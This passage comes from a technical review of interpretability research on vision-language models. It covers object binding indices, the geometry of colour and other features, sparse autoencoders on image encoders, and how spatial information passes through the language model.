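Two further tests are less convincing. In a test with photographs, the researchers asked the model for a numbered list of objects, recorded the heads' outputs just before the first item, and inserted the average before the second. They predicted that the model would repeat the first object. But a vector recorded after "1." might encode only "first item in the list", with nothing about the image, and that would also make the model repeat the object. In a counting task, switching off the 250 highest-scoring of the 2,560 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-32B reduced accuracy to zero, while switching off the 500 lowest-scoring heads left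 it near 70 per cent. The comparison is unfair because the low-scoring heads may do little in any task.

### An index shared by picture and text

Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi, in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, tested whether an index can connect an object in a picture with a word in a text. In a typical example, the picture showed a green sphere and a red cube, and the text said that the green object contained item P and the red object contained item I. The question was which item the sphere contained. Answering it requires linking the sphere to its colour in the picture, and that colour to the item in the text.

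They assumed that the activations for object number k are a sum of two parts,

Z = f(object) + b(k)

where f encodes the object and b(k) is its index. To estimate the difference between the two indices, they took pairs of examples in which the same object was first in one and second in the other, and averaged the difference in activations. They did this with shapes, colours and letters that did not occur in the test. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, they then added the difference to one object's image tokens and subtracted it from the other's, and did the same with the words for the items and colours. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer.

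| Indices exchanged | Questions about the first object (%) | Questions about the second object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Objects in the image | 0 | 5 |
| Items in the text | 5 | 0 |
| Objects and items | 100 | 95 |
| Colour words | 100 | 100 |

Swapping the indices on one side broke the links, and swapping them on both sides restored them, just as a list keeps its pairings if a and b are swapped throughout. The colour words had no effect, presumably because the items already carried the right index by the time the question came. Random vectors of the same length also had no effect. The index vectors came from different shapes and colours, so the result is also direct evidence that the index combines with new contents.

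However, the experiment does not show that the index is arbitrary. The objects were always in the same two places, so the vector that Saravanan and colleagues estimated might be the difference between those places. They swapped the positions that the language model assigns to the tokens, and the answers stayed the same, but this swap would not remove any position information that the image encoder had already added to the tokens.

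Their edits worked best when they included a three-token border around each object, which itself took up 5 × 5 tokens. This makes it more likely that Cui and colleagues' single-square swaps failed only because they left out the nearest neighbours.

### When models mix up properties

Early evidence that vision-language models have trouble with binding came from their behaviour. Assouel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Campbell and others, which found that the models struggled under the same conditions that make binding hard for people. The most important condition is that objects share properties. A picture with a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle is harder than one with four different colours and four different shapes, because neither "red" nor "square" picks out a single object.

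Assouel and colleagues used both kinds of picture in their description task. When objects shared colours and shapes, the index-selecting heads encoded places less accurately. To test whether this caused the errors, they recorded the heads' average output for each place in the easy pictures and inserted these averages while the models described the hard pictures.

| Model | Distinct objects (%) | Shared properties (%) | Shared properties, index inserted (%) |
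|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 70.3 | 27.5 | 32.1 |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 75.0 | 41.2 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 91.2 | 69.0 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.9 | 51.2 | 62.3 |

Accuracy rose in every model, so a poor index causes some of the errors. But the change closed only half of the gap between easy and hard pictures at best, and about a tenth at worst. The change also gave the model a clean signal for where the missing object was, which is most of what the task requires. Many of the remaining errors probably arise later, when the model retrieves the properties.

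Kang and colleagues found a similar connection in photographs, using the position tags they had discovered on the words for objects. In LLaVA 1.5 7B and an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the tags were further from the objects' true positions when the model answered wrongly. In these cases, the language model seems to have reasoned correctly from a wrong position.

Newer models do well when binding is easy. Qwen3-VL-8B scored perfectly on coloured shapes, but Cui and colleagues always gave each colour the same shape, so the model never had to distinguish a red square from a red circle. On their stitched photographs of household objects, scores ranged from 44 per cent for Pixtral to 88 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B. All the models in these experiments are open and fairly small, and the leading models of 2026 may make far fewer errors.

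### Which patches belong together?

An object usually covers many patches, so binding also involves grouping them. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on pairs of patch vectors from image encoders to predict whether the two patches came from the same object.

Their linear probe gives each patch vector x a score s(x) = Wx and answers "same object" if s(x) + s(y) + b is positive. No encoder could make this work. Take two patches x and x′ from our square, and two patches y and y′ from the circle. To accept both pairs that belong together, the probe needs

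s(x) + s(x′) + b > 0 and s(y) + s(y′) + b > 0

Adding these and regrouping the terms gives

[s(x) + s(y) + b] + [s(x′) + s(y′) + b] > 0

At least one of the brackets must be positive, so the probe wrongly joins a patch of the square to a patch of the circle.

A quadratic probe avoids this by multiplying the two vectors:

score = xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b

where W₁ and W₂ project the vectors onto fewer dimensions and the score grows with the match between the projections. On photographs, it was right 90.2 per cent of the time for the best DINOv2 model, 82.9 per cent for CLIP and 76.3 per cent for MAE, an encoder that learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images. Always answering "different" would have been right 72.6 per cent of the time.

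The linear probe would fail however an encoder represented objects, even if every patch carried a perfect label such as "object 1". Its worse results therefore do not establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that encoders represent the relation in quadratic form. Their comparison of the quadratic probe with one that first assigned each patch to an object, and then compared the assignments, is more relevant to the format. The quadratic probe did better, which suggests that the patches lack clean labels, although assigning patches to objects may also be harder to learn.

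Li and colleagues also disrupted the signal in DINOv2. They used the probe to isolate the part of each vector that carries the signal, shuffled these parts among the patches of an image, and retrained a simple readout that outlines individual objects. The average overlap with the correct outlines fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent. Giving all patches of an object the same average signal raised it to 37.0 per cent. The shuffle also increased the model's training loss from 0.618 to 0.675, so the signal seems to help with the task the encoder learned. They do not claim to have shown that binding itself causes the better outlines, and shuffling other parts of the vectors might also worsen the results.

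The signal depends on position. In a test image with two identical red cars, only the positional encoding can distinguish corresponding patches. The middle layers of DINOv2 distinguished the two cars, but the last layers increasingly grouped them. Probes also became worse at reading a patch's coordinates around the same depth.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, then measured how the signal changes with distance. If all patches of an object carried the same discrete label, a probe should join distant patches of the object as readily as close ones. Instead, the probability that the probe joined two patches of one object followed

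P(d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is their distance in patches. For DINOv3 on everyday photographs, it fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for those more than fifteen patches apart. CLIP showed a similar decline. The part that remains at long distances appears to track the kind of object, because the probe often confused two objects of the same class.

Singal points out that some decline is unsurprising, since nearby patches tend to have similar features. The results are still evidence against these encoders giving each object one discrete label, though a language model that receives their output might build a more discrete index.

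### Index or coordinate?

Assouel and colleagues, like Cui and colleagues, call their indices symbolic because the indices are independent of the object. The same objection applies, since a coordinate is also independent of the object. The tensor product doesn't need a fixed set of roles, because the vector for a role can vary smoothly with position.

The two kinds of index predict different errors. Suppose a model binds red to the role r₁ and blue to the role r₂, both vectors of length one. Looking up the colour at r₁ gives

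(red ⊗ r₁ + blue ⊗ r₂) r₁ = red + (r₁ · r₂) blue

If the roles are unrelated labels with orthogonal vectors, r₁ · r₂ is zero and the answer is pure red. If they are coordinates that vary smoothly, nearby places have similar vectors, so the answer for two nearby objects includes some blue. Models that use coordinates should therefore mix up the properties of neighbouring objects more often than those of distant ones.

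A model could encode relative positions with either discrete symbols or coordinates. Assouel and colleagues placed 2 × 2 groups of objects in different corners of a 3 × 3 grid, so that the central cell was the bottom right of one group and the top left of another. In the Qwen models, the index mainly followed an object's place within its group, but this was less clear in the LLaVA models. A coordinate would also follow an object's place within its group if the model measured it from the group's edge. With only two rows and two columns, "second column" and "one step to the right" refer to the same objects.

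A sharper test is to give the model an index halfway between two others. For example, if five objects sit in a row at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, a researcher could average the index vectors of the first and last objects, insert the result, and ask the model what colour the selected object is.

| If the index is | the halfway value should select |
|---|---|
| a coordinate | the fourth object, which is closest to position 5 |
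| a rank in the row | the third object, halfway between first and fifth |
| an arbitrary label | no particular object, or a mixture of the first and last |

The uneven spacing matters because a coordinate and a rank would both select the third object if the gaps were equal. Using more than two objects also matters because, with only two, the model has to choose one colour or the other, so its answer could flip suddenly even if the index varied smoothly.

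A failure would be harder to interpret. If a model encodes position as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), the average of the vectors for 0 and θ points in the right direction, but its length is only cos(θ/2), which is zero for opposite points. The researcher would have to rescale the average, or record the index from pictures in which an object stands at the halfway position.

Kang and colleagues came closest to this test in vision-language models when they moved an object's position tag between those of two other objects. The model's shift towards "in between" favours an ordered code over arbitrary labels. But each tag came from a place where objects had stood, and the places were evenly spaced, so the experiment cannot show whether the tags encode ranks or coordinates. Assouel and colleagues and Saravanan and colleagues swapped indices only between places that objects occupied.

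According to Li and colleagues, Feng and Steinhardt found in 2023 that the vectors binding names to attributes in text-only language models remain meaningful when combined linearly, and that vectors close to each other are hard to tell apart. Unrelated labels would not behave this way, so even an index for words in a sentence may be less discrete than the word "symbol" suggests.

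## Are properties encoded as separate directions or along continuous surfaces?

Once a language model has selected an object, such as the red square in our picture, it still has to determine the object's colour. Some vector must encode that colour, for example a single patch token from the middle of the square. The same token may also encode shape, position and many other properties. It could encode colour as a discrete category or as a value on a continuous scale, regardless of how the tokens are laid out.

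### A sum of directions

Research on features often starts from the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, an activation vector really is a sum of the kind that a sparse autoencoder fits, in which each direction d stands for one concept and z is its strength:

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states the hypothesis with three conditions: there are many more directions than dimensions, any two directions are nearly perpendicular, and only a few directions have nonzero strength in any one vector.

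The first two conditions can both hold if small overlaps between directions are acceptable. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles, but for far more at nearly right angles. Fel and colleagues computed an arrangement of 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions in which every pair was at least 86° apart. When a network packs more concepts than dimensions into its activations this way, researchers say the concepts are in superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists superposition and the linear representation hypothesis among the field's core hypotheses.

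The price of superposition is interference. Suppose a later layer reads how red a patch is by taking the dot product with the direction for red:

h · d(red) = z(red) + the sum of zⱼ (dⱼ · d(red)) over the other active concepts

At 86°, each overlap is at most about 0.066. If eight concepts are active with strength 1, the other seven can shift the reading by at most 0.46, and normally by much less because the overlaps partly cancel. With a hundred active concepts, the worst error would be 6.5, and the reading could be useless. The hypothesis therefore requires most strengths to be zero.

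A linear code built from a dictionary of concepts can still be continuous, because the strength of each direction can take any value. For example, the strength of one direction might rise steadily with redness. The code would be discrete only if the strength took very few values, such as 1 for everything people call red and 0 for everything else. To tell a continuous code from a discrete one, a researcher has to change the colour in small steps and measure the strength at each step. Even then, a graded strength might reflect how much of the patch is red, or how strong the network's evidence for red is, instead of the shade.

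### Hue on a circle

Some properties do not fit on one direction. Hue runs from red through yellow, green and blue to purple, and back to red. The simplest code that gives nearby hues nearby vectors is a circle:

v(θ) = (cos θ) u + (sin θ) w

where θ is the hue as an angle, and u and w are two perpendicular directions of length one. The dot product of two hues is then cos(θ − θ′), which is close to 1 for red and orange and −1 for opposite hues.

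Reading the hue from u alone gives cos θ, which is the same for yellow at 60° and magenta at 300°. Every other direction has the same problem, because a reading that varies smoothly around a closed loop has to rise and come back down, so it must give some different hues the same value. A single direction can therefore represent one particular hue, as u does for red, but it can't distinguish all the hues.

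A more general hypothesis therefore replaces each direction with a surface, which researchers call a manifold:

h = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ

Here each m is a point on its own low-dimensional surface, and only a few surfaces contribute to any one vector. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) note in *Structuring Sparsity* that this separates which surfaces contribute to a token's vector from where the point lies on each surface. For the red square, the hue circle would contribute a point at 0°. An ordinary feature direction is the special case in which the surface is a straight line.

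The hypotheses differ in what should happen to a token if the square changes gradually from red to orange.

| How the token encodes hue | As the square turns from red to orange | With tokens laid out like the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Colour directions that are on or off | Nothing changes until the code jumps from red to orange | Digital map |
| Colour directions with graded strengths | Red weakens while orange strengthens | Analogue map |
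| Points spaced evenly on a circle | The vector turns steadily | Analogue map |
| Points bunched around the colour names | The vector moves slowly near each name and quickly in between | Analogue map with some features of a digital one |

Savietto and colleagues came close to running this test on Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. They made pictures of a single square in 100 hues, spaced evenly around the HSV colour wheel. For each hue, they averaged the relevant image tokens, subtracted the overall average, and scaled the result to length one. The 100 vectors formed a closed curve. The similarity between two vectors fell steadily as their hues moved up to 90° apart, but beyond 90° it reached a minimum and rose again. This would not happen on a plain circle, so the curve must bend through more than two dimensions.

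The spacing was uneven, with the greens bunched together, as in the last row of the table. Savietto and colleagues suggest that the language model's words warp the curve, though they leave the cause open in their conclusion. There are reasons to doubt this explanation. Equal steps on the HSV wheel do not look equal to people, and a wide range of the wheel looks green, so even a code that followed human perception closely would bunch the greens. Because Gemma's encoder stayed fixed, its language model could have influenced only the projector, yet Gemma's pattern of similarities correlated at 0.94 or more with those of the other two models. Uneven spacing also occurs without text. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) found that similarity between colours depends on the starting hue and the direction of the change, and that this structure is particularly sharp in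 DINOv2, which was trained on images alone.

When a model had to choose which of 4 to 12 colours was most similar to a target, its confidence correlated more strongly with the similarity between the colour vectors (0.78 to 0.84) than with distance on the colour wheel (0.60 to 0.66). The two measures predicted which colour it chose about equally well.

Savietto and colleagues changed the vectors for six basic colours. In every image token of a photograph, they removed the component along the direction for the object's colour and added the same amount along the direction for another colour. The models then reported the new colour in 85 to 96 per cent of trials, so directions for named colours do affect the answers. However, replacing red with blue cannot show whether the model treats the shades between red and orange differently. The experiment also cannot show whether the layout of the tokens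 matters, because it changed every token in the same way.

Colour and shape appear to be encoded as separate parts that are added together. Savietto and colleagues compared vectors for 36 objects, such as a red square and a blue triangle, and found that similarity depended on whether two objects shared a colour or a shape, but not on which one they shared. One would expect this if the vector for a red square were roughly a red part plus a square part. But each vector was an average over many tokens. If some tokens encoded mainly colour and others mainly outline, the average would look like a sum of two parts even if no single token did.

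### What DINOv2's tokens contain

Fel, Wang and colleagues tested the linear hypothesis on far more than colours. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a DINOv2 model that turns each picture into 256 patch tokens, four registers and one summary token. The autoencoder's dictionary had 32,000 directions, about eight of which were active per token. After training on 1.4 million photographs, the autoencoder accounted for more than 88 per cent of the variation in the tokens. Ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to find different directions each time they are trained, so the researchers made theirs more stable by requiring every direction to be a mixture of real activations.

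They then asked which concepts matter for three tasks. In each task, a linear readout makes the prediction from the tokens, so a concept's contribution is its average strength multiplied by how well its direction matches the readout. Recognising the kind of object used a wide range of concepts. Outlining objects relied on a small cluster, and the 50 most important concepts in it were all active along contours. To study depth judgements, the researchers altered pictures in five ways, such as blurring them or warping their geometry, and recorded which concepts responded. Many fell into three groups, responding to perspective lines, shadows or changes in fine texture, although some responded to a mixture.

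For classes such as rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three concepts most important for recognition was typically active almost everywhere except on the animal. It disappeared when the animal did, so it was not a background detector. The researchers covered random parts of the pictures thousands of times and confirmed that the strength of these "Elsewhere" concepts depended mostly on the animal. A token from the grass can thus carry information about a rabbit several patches away, which violates the parts principle more clearly than most of the evidence on spreading. This also fits Shi and colleagues' results on background tokens.

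Fel and colleagues interpret an Elsewhere concept as a kind of negation: "the object exists, but this token is not it". That would be striking, because maps cannot easily express negation. But such a concept could also arise without the network representing any negation. Suppose the encoder spreads the information "there is a rabbit in this picture" over all tokens. The autoencoder can use only about eight concepts per token. On the rabbit itself, it may use them for ears, fur and eyes, leaving room for the general fact only in the background.

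Other results fit the linear hypothesis badly. Three concepts, for left, right and bottom, were active across the whole dataset, so the code isn't sparse throughout. Many directions were also far from perpendicular. The method may partly explain this, because the directions are mixtures of real activations and will be similar if those activations are close together. But some directions formed nearly opposite pairs, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. The autoencoder allows only positive strengths, so it needs two directions to cover one scale from black to white. Two concepts that look separate in the dictionary may therefore be opposite ends of the same scale.

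Over the layers, the encoding of position changed from something like a separate label for each place in the grid to something like a pair of continuous coordinates. Linear probes could identify a token's exact place almost perfectly up to layer 8, after which their accuracy collapsed. Over the same layers, the vectors for the 256 places went from spanning many dimensions to lying close to a flat, two-dimensional sheet. Coordinates can in principle be as precise as labels, but neighbouring places are close together on a small sheet, so other information in the token can easily make them hard to tell apart.

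When the researchers removed this sheet from an image's tokens, the remaining vectors still varied smoothly across the image and followed the outlines of objects, so the smoothness does not come only from the positional encoding.

### Mixtures of landmarks

To explain the smoothness, Fel and colleagues propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis. A token chooses a few groups of landmarks, takes a weighted average within each group, and adds up the averages:

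h = Σᵢ (wᵢ₁aᵢ₁ + wᵢ₂aᵢ₂ + …)

The a's are landmarks, and the weights w in each group are never negative and add up to one. A token might be mostly "rabbit" in a group of animals, between "left" and "centre" in a group of positions, and near "foreground" in a group of depths. Each group's weighted average of landmarks lies in a convex region, one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. The name comes from the mathematician Hermann Minkowski, because adding these regions gives their Minkowski sum.

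On this view, features are partly discrete and partly continuous, since the set of landmarks is fixed but their mixtures can vary by any amount. Concepts also have limits, because moving a token towards the "rabbit" landmark makes it more rabbit-like only until it reaches the landmark, whereas a feature encoded as a direction can keep getting stronger indefinitely.

The hypothesis is based partly on the mathematics of attention. Each attention head outputs an average of value vectors, with positive weights that add up to one, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads. This has the right form, but the value vectors are computed from the input picture and so change from picture to picture, whereas the landmark for "rabbit" should be the same for all pictures. The argument therefore doesn't establish that the network has a fixed set of landmarks.

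The researchers call their experimental evidence preliminary, and it is weaker than it may appear. In one test, a straight line between two tokens moved away from the data, whereas a path through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it, but only because the path consisted of real tokens. A Minkowski sum of convex regions is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The line's departure from the data therefore fits the hypothesis only if different tokens use different groups of landmarks, or if the tokens leave much of the region empty. Any curved surface would also give the same result.

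In another test, mixtures of ten landmarks reconstructed the tokens of a picture better than the sparse autoencoder did. But the researchers fitted the landmarks to that one picture, while the autoencoder used a single dictionary for all pictures. Mixtures of ten landmarks span at most nine dimensions, so principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the best-fitting flat space, would do at least as well with nine dimensions and no landmarks. The test is good evidence that the tokens of one picture vary in only a few ways, which would also be true if they lay near a smooth surface.

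Finally, the landmarks tended to be active in clusters, as the hypothesis predicts, but features of many other kinds might do the same. Even if the hypothesis is true, researchers normally cannot identify the groups from one layer's activations. For instance, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of three line segments and also of two triangles, so a researcher who found one could not tell whether the network had combined three scales or two sets of three landmarks. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to decide.

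### Encoders that learned from captions

DINOv2 never saw text, but the encoders in most vision-language models learned from images paired with captions, which might make their features more word-like. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, using photographs and their captions. Five autoencoders trained on SigLIP 2 learned dictionaries of 4,096 concepts each, with an average similarity of only 0.16. But 512 concepts accounted for about 99 per cent of the total activation, and their similarity was 0.92. The stable concepts included "red" and "two women", while rare ones such as "yaks" changed from run to run.

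The main concepts are therefore unlikely to be accidents of training the autoencoder. Their stability doesn't show that the code is discrete, though, because a stable direction for red can be active to different degrees. Papadimitriou and colleagues compared the autoencoders only with other methods that use sums of directions, so surfaces might still fit better. They also used a single vector for each picture, so their results may not hold for patch tokens.

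Nearly all the activation was in concepts that responded almost only to pictures or almost only to text. If CLIP-style training had produced a shared set of concepts, a picture of a red flower and the word "red" should activate the same one. Some of the separation comes from the autoencoder, which keeps only the strongest concepts for each input, so a concept can respond only to pictures even if its direction favors neither pictures nor text. Many picture concepts still had directions close to those of matching text concepts.

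*Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes a version of CLIP whose features are sparse by design, and a vision-language model that uses those features. This version remains competitive with ordinary CLIP, so a sparse code is good enough for these tasks, but ordinary CLIP may work differently.

*Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) gives more direct evidence about gradation. It compares eleven encoders with a model of human colour naming in which a colour can belong partly to several categories, such as red and dark red. Using pictures of shaded balls in 330 colours, it measures how well the similarities between colours in each encoder match those in the naming model. The correlation was 0.67 for the best version of MAE (which learned without captions), 0.54 for SigLIP 2 and 0.53 for a large CLIP model. In the encoders that learned from captions, the correlation was high at the input and declined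 steadily through the layers.

This decline could mean that the encoders replace shades with names. If so, colours with the same name should form tight groups at the output. The groups were slightly tighter in CLIP and SigLIP 2 than in MAE, but all were loose and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Another explanation is that other information displaces colour, particularly colour outside the main object. On photographs, probes on the caption-trained encoders were 12 to 14 percentage points better at naming the colour of the foreground object than the colour of the background, while for MAE the difference was at most 2 points.

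Which encoder comes closest to human vision also depends on the measure. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) describes a comparison by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi in which, out of 16 networks, only CLIP models matched the fine structure of human similarity judgments. According to the paper, flat patches of colour show where colours lie in a vector space but not how a network encodes colour together with the spatial content of real images. The same limitation applies to the single squares that produced the hue curve.

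### Curves and lighting

Vision researchers faced the question of whether properties are encoded separately or continuously before vision-language models were common. In 2020, Cammarata and others described neurons in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that each responded to curves of a particular orientation. These neurons seemed to form a small set of discrete curve detectors, with gaps between some of the orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features for several of the missing orientations. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) also describes curve detectors in vision transformers.

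In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues argue that the InceptionV1 curve detectors are pieces of one surface. Their method groups directions into blocks and chooses a few blocks for each vector, so a concept can vary in several dimensions within its block. A single block covered every curve orientation. As a curve's angle θ went through a full turn, the block's output traced a closed path. They divided this path into components that repeat once, twice or three times per turn, like cos θ, cos 2θ and cos 3θ, which made up 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variation. The second component is the same for a curve and the same curve rotated by 180°, which explains why some of the original neurons responded to both. Similar components could produce the rise in similarity between distant hues.

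When the researchers also applied the method to DINOv3, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the most compact description of its tokens. The average block used about three dimensions even when it was allowed sixteen. This does not show that the features lie on curved surfaces, because three separate directions that tend to be active together would also produce a block that uses three dimensions.

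Lighting provides a better test because the experimenters could control it. They rendered twelve objects while moving a simulated sun. For all twelve, the strength of one block followed the amount of light on the object, and the strength of another followed the shadows. Position within the first block also varied with the amount of light. DINOv3 also learned without captions. The researchers treat the idea that its activations are sums of surfaces as a hypothesis.

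### Surfaces without a layout

Nearby points on the hue curve stand for similar colours, which may be at opposite ends of the picture, so the curve is not a map of the image even if a plot of it looks like one. The whole curve can exist in one token, or in CLIP's pooled vector, which has no layout. It would supply the elements of an analogue map only if many tokens each had their own point on such a curve and later layers used the layout of those tokens. Surfaces can even represent differences between kinds of things. One block in DINOv3 covers cabbages and cauliflowers, and images that the researchers generated from points along it changed smoothly from leaves to florets.

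The position sheet in DINOv2 is different because its points stand for places and are arranged roughly like the patches. But each token has only one point on the sheet, which gives its own location, so the sheet could support either a map or a list of coordinates.

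## What happens to spatial content when the language model reads it?

A vision-language model answers in words, so it eventually has to use the layout of a scene to choose between words such as "left" and "right". The image tokens could turn into word-like features as they pass through the language model. They could also keep the scene's layout while the model extracts only the fact needed to answer the question and encodes it elsewhere, such as in the last token of the prompt.

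### When image tokens start to resemble text

*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* looked for such a conversion in its model, which uses a linear map to connect CLIP to a fixed language model, a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Because the language model was unchanged, the researchers could use sparse autoencoders that another team had already trained on its activations for text. If an image token resembles the states that text normally produces, such an autoencoder should rebuild it accurately from a few dictionary elements.

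They measured the reconstruction error and the share of active elements at each of Gemma's 26 layers, using 5,000 examples. To test whether the active elements fitted the picture, they took the three strongest elements across all the image tokens in each of 1,000 examples and used GPT-4o to judge whether the description of any of them strongly matched something in the picture. They left out elements that were active for more than 5 per cent of the pictures or 0.5 per cent of the text data.

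The error and the number of active elements fell, and the share of examples with a matching description rose steeply, before all three levelled off around layer 18. The researchers conclude that the visual representations are "fully mapped" onto the language model's features at this depth.

That is too strong. A dictionary learned from text may have no elements for visual details that text rarely expresses, and anything it cannot express ends up in the reconstruction error. The description test also ignores location. In our picture of a red square and a blue circle, an element for "red" would pass the test wherever in the image it was active. We can therefore learn about the elements of the representation from this result, but little about their arrangement. By layer 18, the tokens could have become something like a digital map, with word-like labels in the right places.

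The design also makes a match with text features more likely, because a fixed language model has no other features. It also reduced performance. The model scored 39.6 per cent on GQA, compared with 62.0 per cent for LLaVA 1.5, whose developers also trained the language model.

Trained language models show a similar pattern. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) studied seven models in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*. In one experiment, they carried the image tokens unchanged past a block of layers and stopped the text tokens from attending to them in those layers. Skipping the first six layers this way preserved more than 90 per cent of the image's benefit, averaged over six benchmarks. Skipping five layers did the most damage in the middle of the model, around layer 8 in LLaVA 1.5 7B, layer 12 in InternVL2-8B and layer 16 in a 4-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision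 model. With text alone, skipping a few early layers reduced performance almost to chance. One explanation is that early layers assemble words from fragments, which image tokens do not need.

Palacios and colleagues also replaced pictures with captions and compared the resulting vectors. The neighbourhoods were most similar in the middle layers, meaning that examples close together as pictures were also close together as captions. But they compared the vectors at the last token of the prompt, where the model has already combined the image with the question. A picture and a sentence can lead to the same state there even if the image tokens have not become anything like a sentence.

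A late match with text features may affect reasoning. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues argue that a model must form a representation of something in a picture before it can recall a fact about it. If that representation is complete only deep in the network, few layers remain for recall. The same could apply to spatial questions that take several steps.

### Lost or unused?

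A model may answer a question about a scene wrongly because it never had the information, or because it had the information but didn't use it. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by comparing the model's answers with what a probe can decode from earlier stages of the model.

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the outputs of the encoder and the projector, after averaging each picture's tokens into one vector. These are some of their results for LLaVA 1.5.

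| Task and model size | Probe on encoder (%) | Probe on projector (%) | Model's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising dog breeds, 7B | 91.9 | 88.7 | 19.9 |
| Counting one to four objects, 7B | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 |
| Left, right, above or below, 7B | 50.2 | 51.0 | 63.0 |
| Left, right, above or below, 13B | 50.5 | 49.0 | 74.0 |

For dog breeds, most of the information reached the language model but did not affect the answer. Chandhok and colleagues suspect the training data, since only 0.17 per cent of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds.

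The spatial task shows the opposite pattern, and they conclude that the encoder loses the information, but the numbers don't support this. The language model gets all its information about the picture from the encoder's output, so if it answers 74 per cent of the questions correctly, that output must contain more than the probe found. Averaging the tokens removed their arrangement before the probe could use it.

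The probe was also at a disadvantage because it was not given the question. In a picture of a dog beside a bench, the right answer depends on whether the question is about the dog or the bench. A probe that could tell "side by side" from "one above the other", but had no information about which object the question concerned, would score 50 per cent. All the encoders in the study scored between 47 and 51 per cent.

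Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) kept more of the spatial information in *Hidden in plain sight*. They joined each of four encoders to the same language model, training only the projector, and tested the resulting models on tasks that depend on visual detail. In three of the tasks below, the model must choose which of four marked points in one picture matches a marked point in another. For the direct readout, they chose the point whose encoder vector was most similar to that of the point to be matched. For depth, they trained a small network on the encoder's features. The table gives the results for DINOv2.

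| Task | Direct readout (%) | Model's answer (%) | Answer with a blank image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same point under a new view or lighting | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Same part of a similar object | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Part with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |

The models often did no better with the picture than without it. But the matching information could still be read from the image tokens through most of the language model, and the clearest losses were in its last layer. Fu and colleagues then trained the encoder, the projector and the language model separately on each task, changing the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model helped most on nearly all the tasks and increased its attention to the marked points.

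The direct readout was an easier task than the model's. The researchers knew where the points were and went straight to those places in the grid, whereas the model had to find the letters A to D in the picture, identify the patches they marked, and compare those patches. The gap therefore shows that the encoder's grid works well as a map when the coordinates are known, and that these language models were bad at looking things up in it. It doesn't show that the language model ignored two vectors it had already singled out. Freezing the language model probably made the gap worse, but Fu and colleagues found similar gaps in three widely used models whose developers had trained all the parts together.

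*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) also suggests that the problem is partly one of lookup. Its method uses attention in deep layers to find the image regions that contain the evidence, then highlights them by selectively masking the image. This improved accuracy in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families without further training.

### From an arrangement to a direction

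In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) come closest to observing a change of format. They used a driving simulator to make pictures that differed in only one way, such as which of a truck's two blinkers was on, and trained probes throughout six small models.

They summarised the encoder's tokens in two ways. One was to average all of them. The other was to average the left and right parts of the picture separately and give the probe both averages. To see why this matters, suppose that a lit blinker adds a direction d to the tokens at its location, and ignore everything else. The two summaries are then, up to a scaling factor,

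| Lit blinker | Average of all tokens | Left and right averages |
|---|---|---|
| Left | d/2 | (d, 0) |
| Right | d/2 | (0, d) |

No probe can tell the rows apart using only the overall average. Given separate averages for the left and right sides, a linear probe can do it by subtracting the right signal from the left. If a probe succeeds with the separate averages but fails with the overall one, the information is in the arrangement of the tokens and not in a feature such as "left blinker on" that individual tokens carry.

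At a distance of five metres, probes on the overall average scored near 0 throughout the encoder, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Probes with separate averages reached about 85 in Ovis2.5 and 73 in Qwen3-VL-2B, or roughly 92 and 86 per cent correct. Then, within one or two middle layers of the language model, the scores of probes on the overall average jumped from about 10 to 90, as the language model turned a difference between places into an explicit signal for the answer.

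Despite the jump, the image tokens may have kept their layout while the model copied a single fact from them into the last token of the prompt. Inside the language model, Theodoridis and colleagues gave the probe that last token as well as the average image token, so the new signal may have been in the last token alone. This would fit Cui and colleagues' finding that the last token comes to encode "the one on the right" in the later layers.

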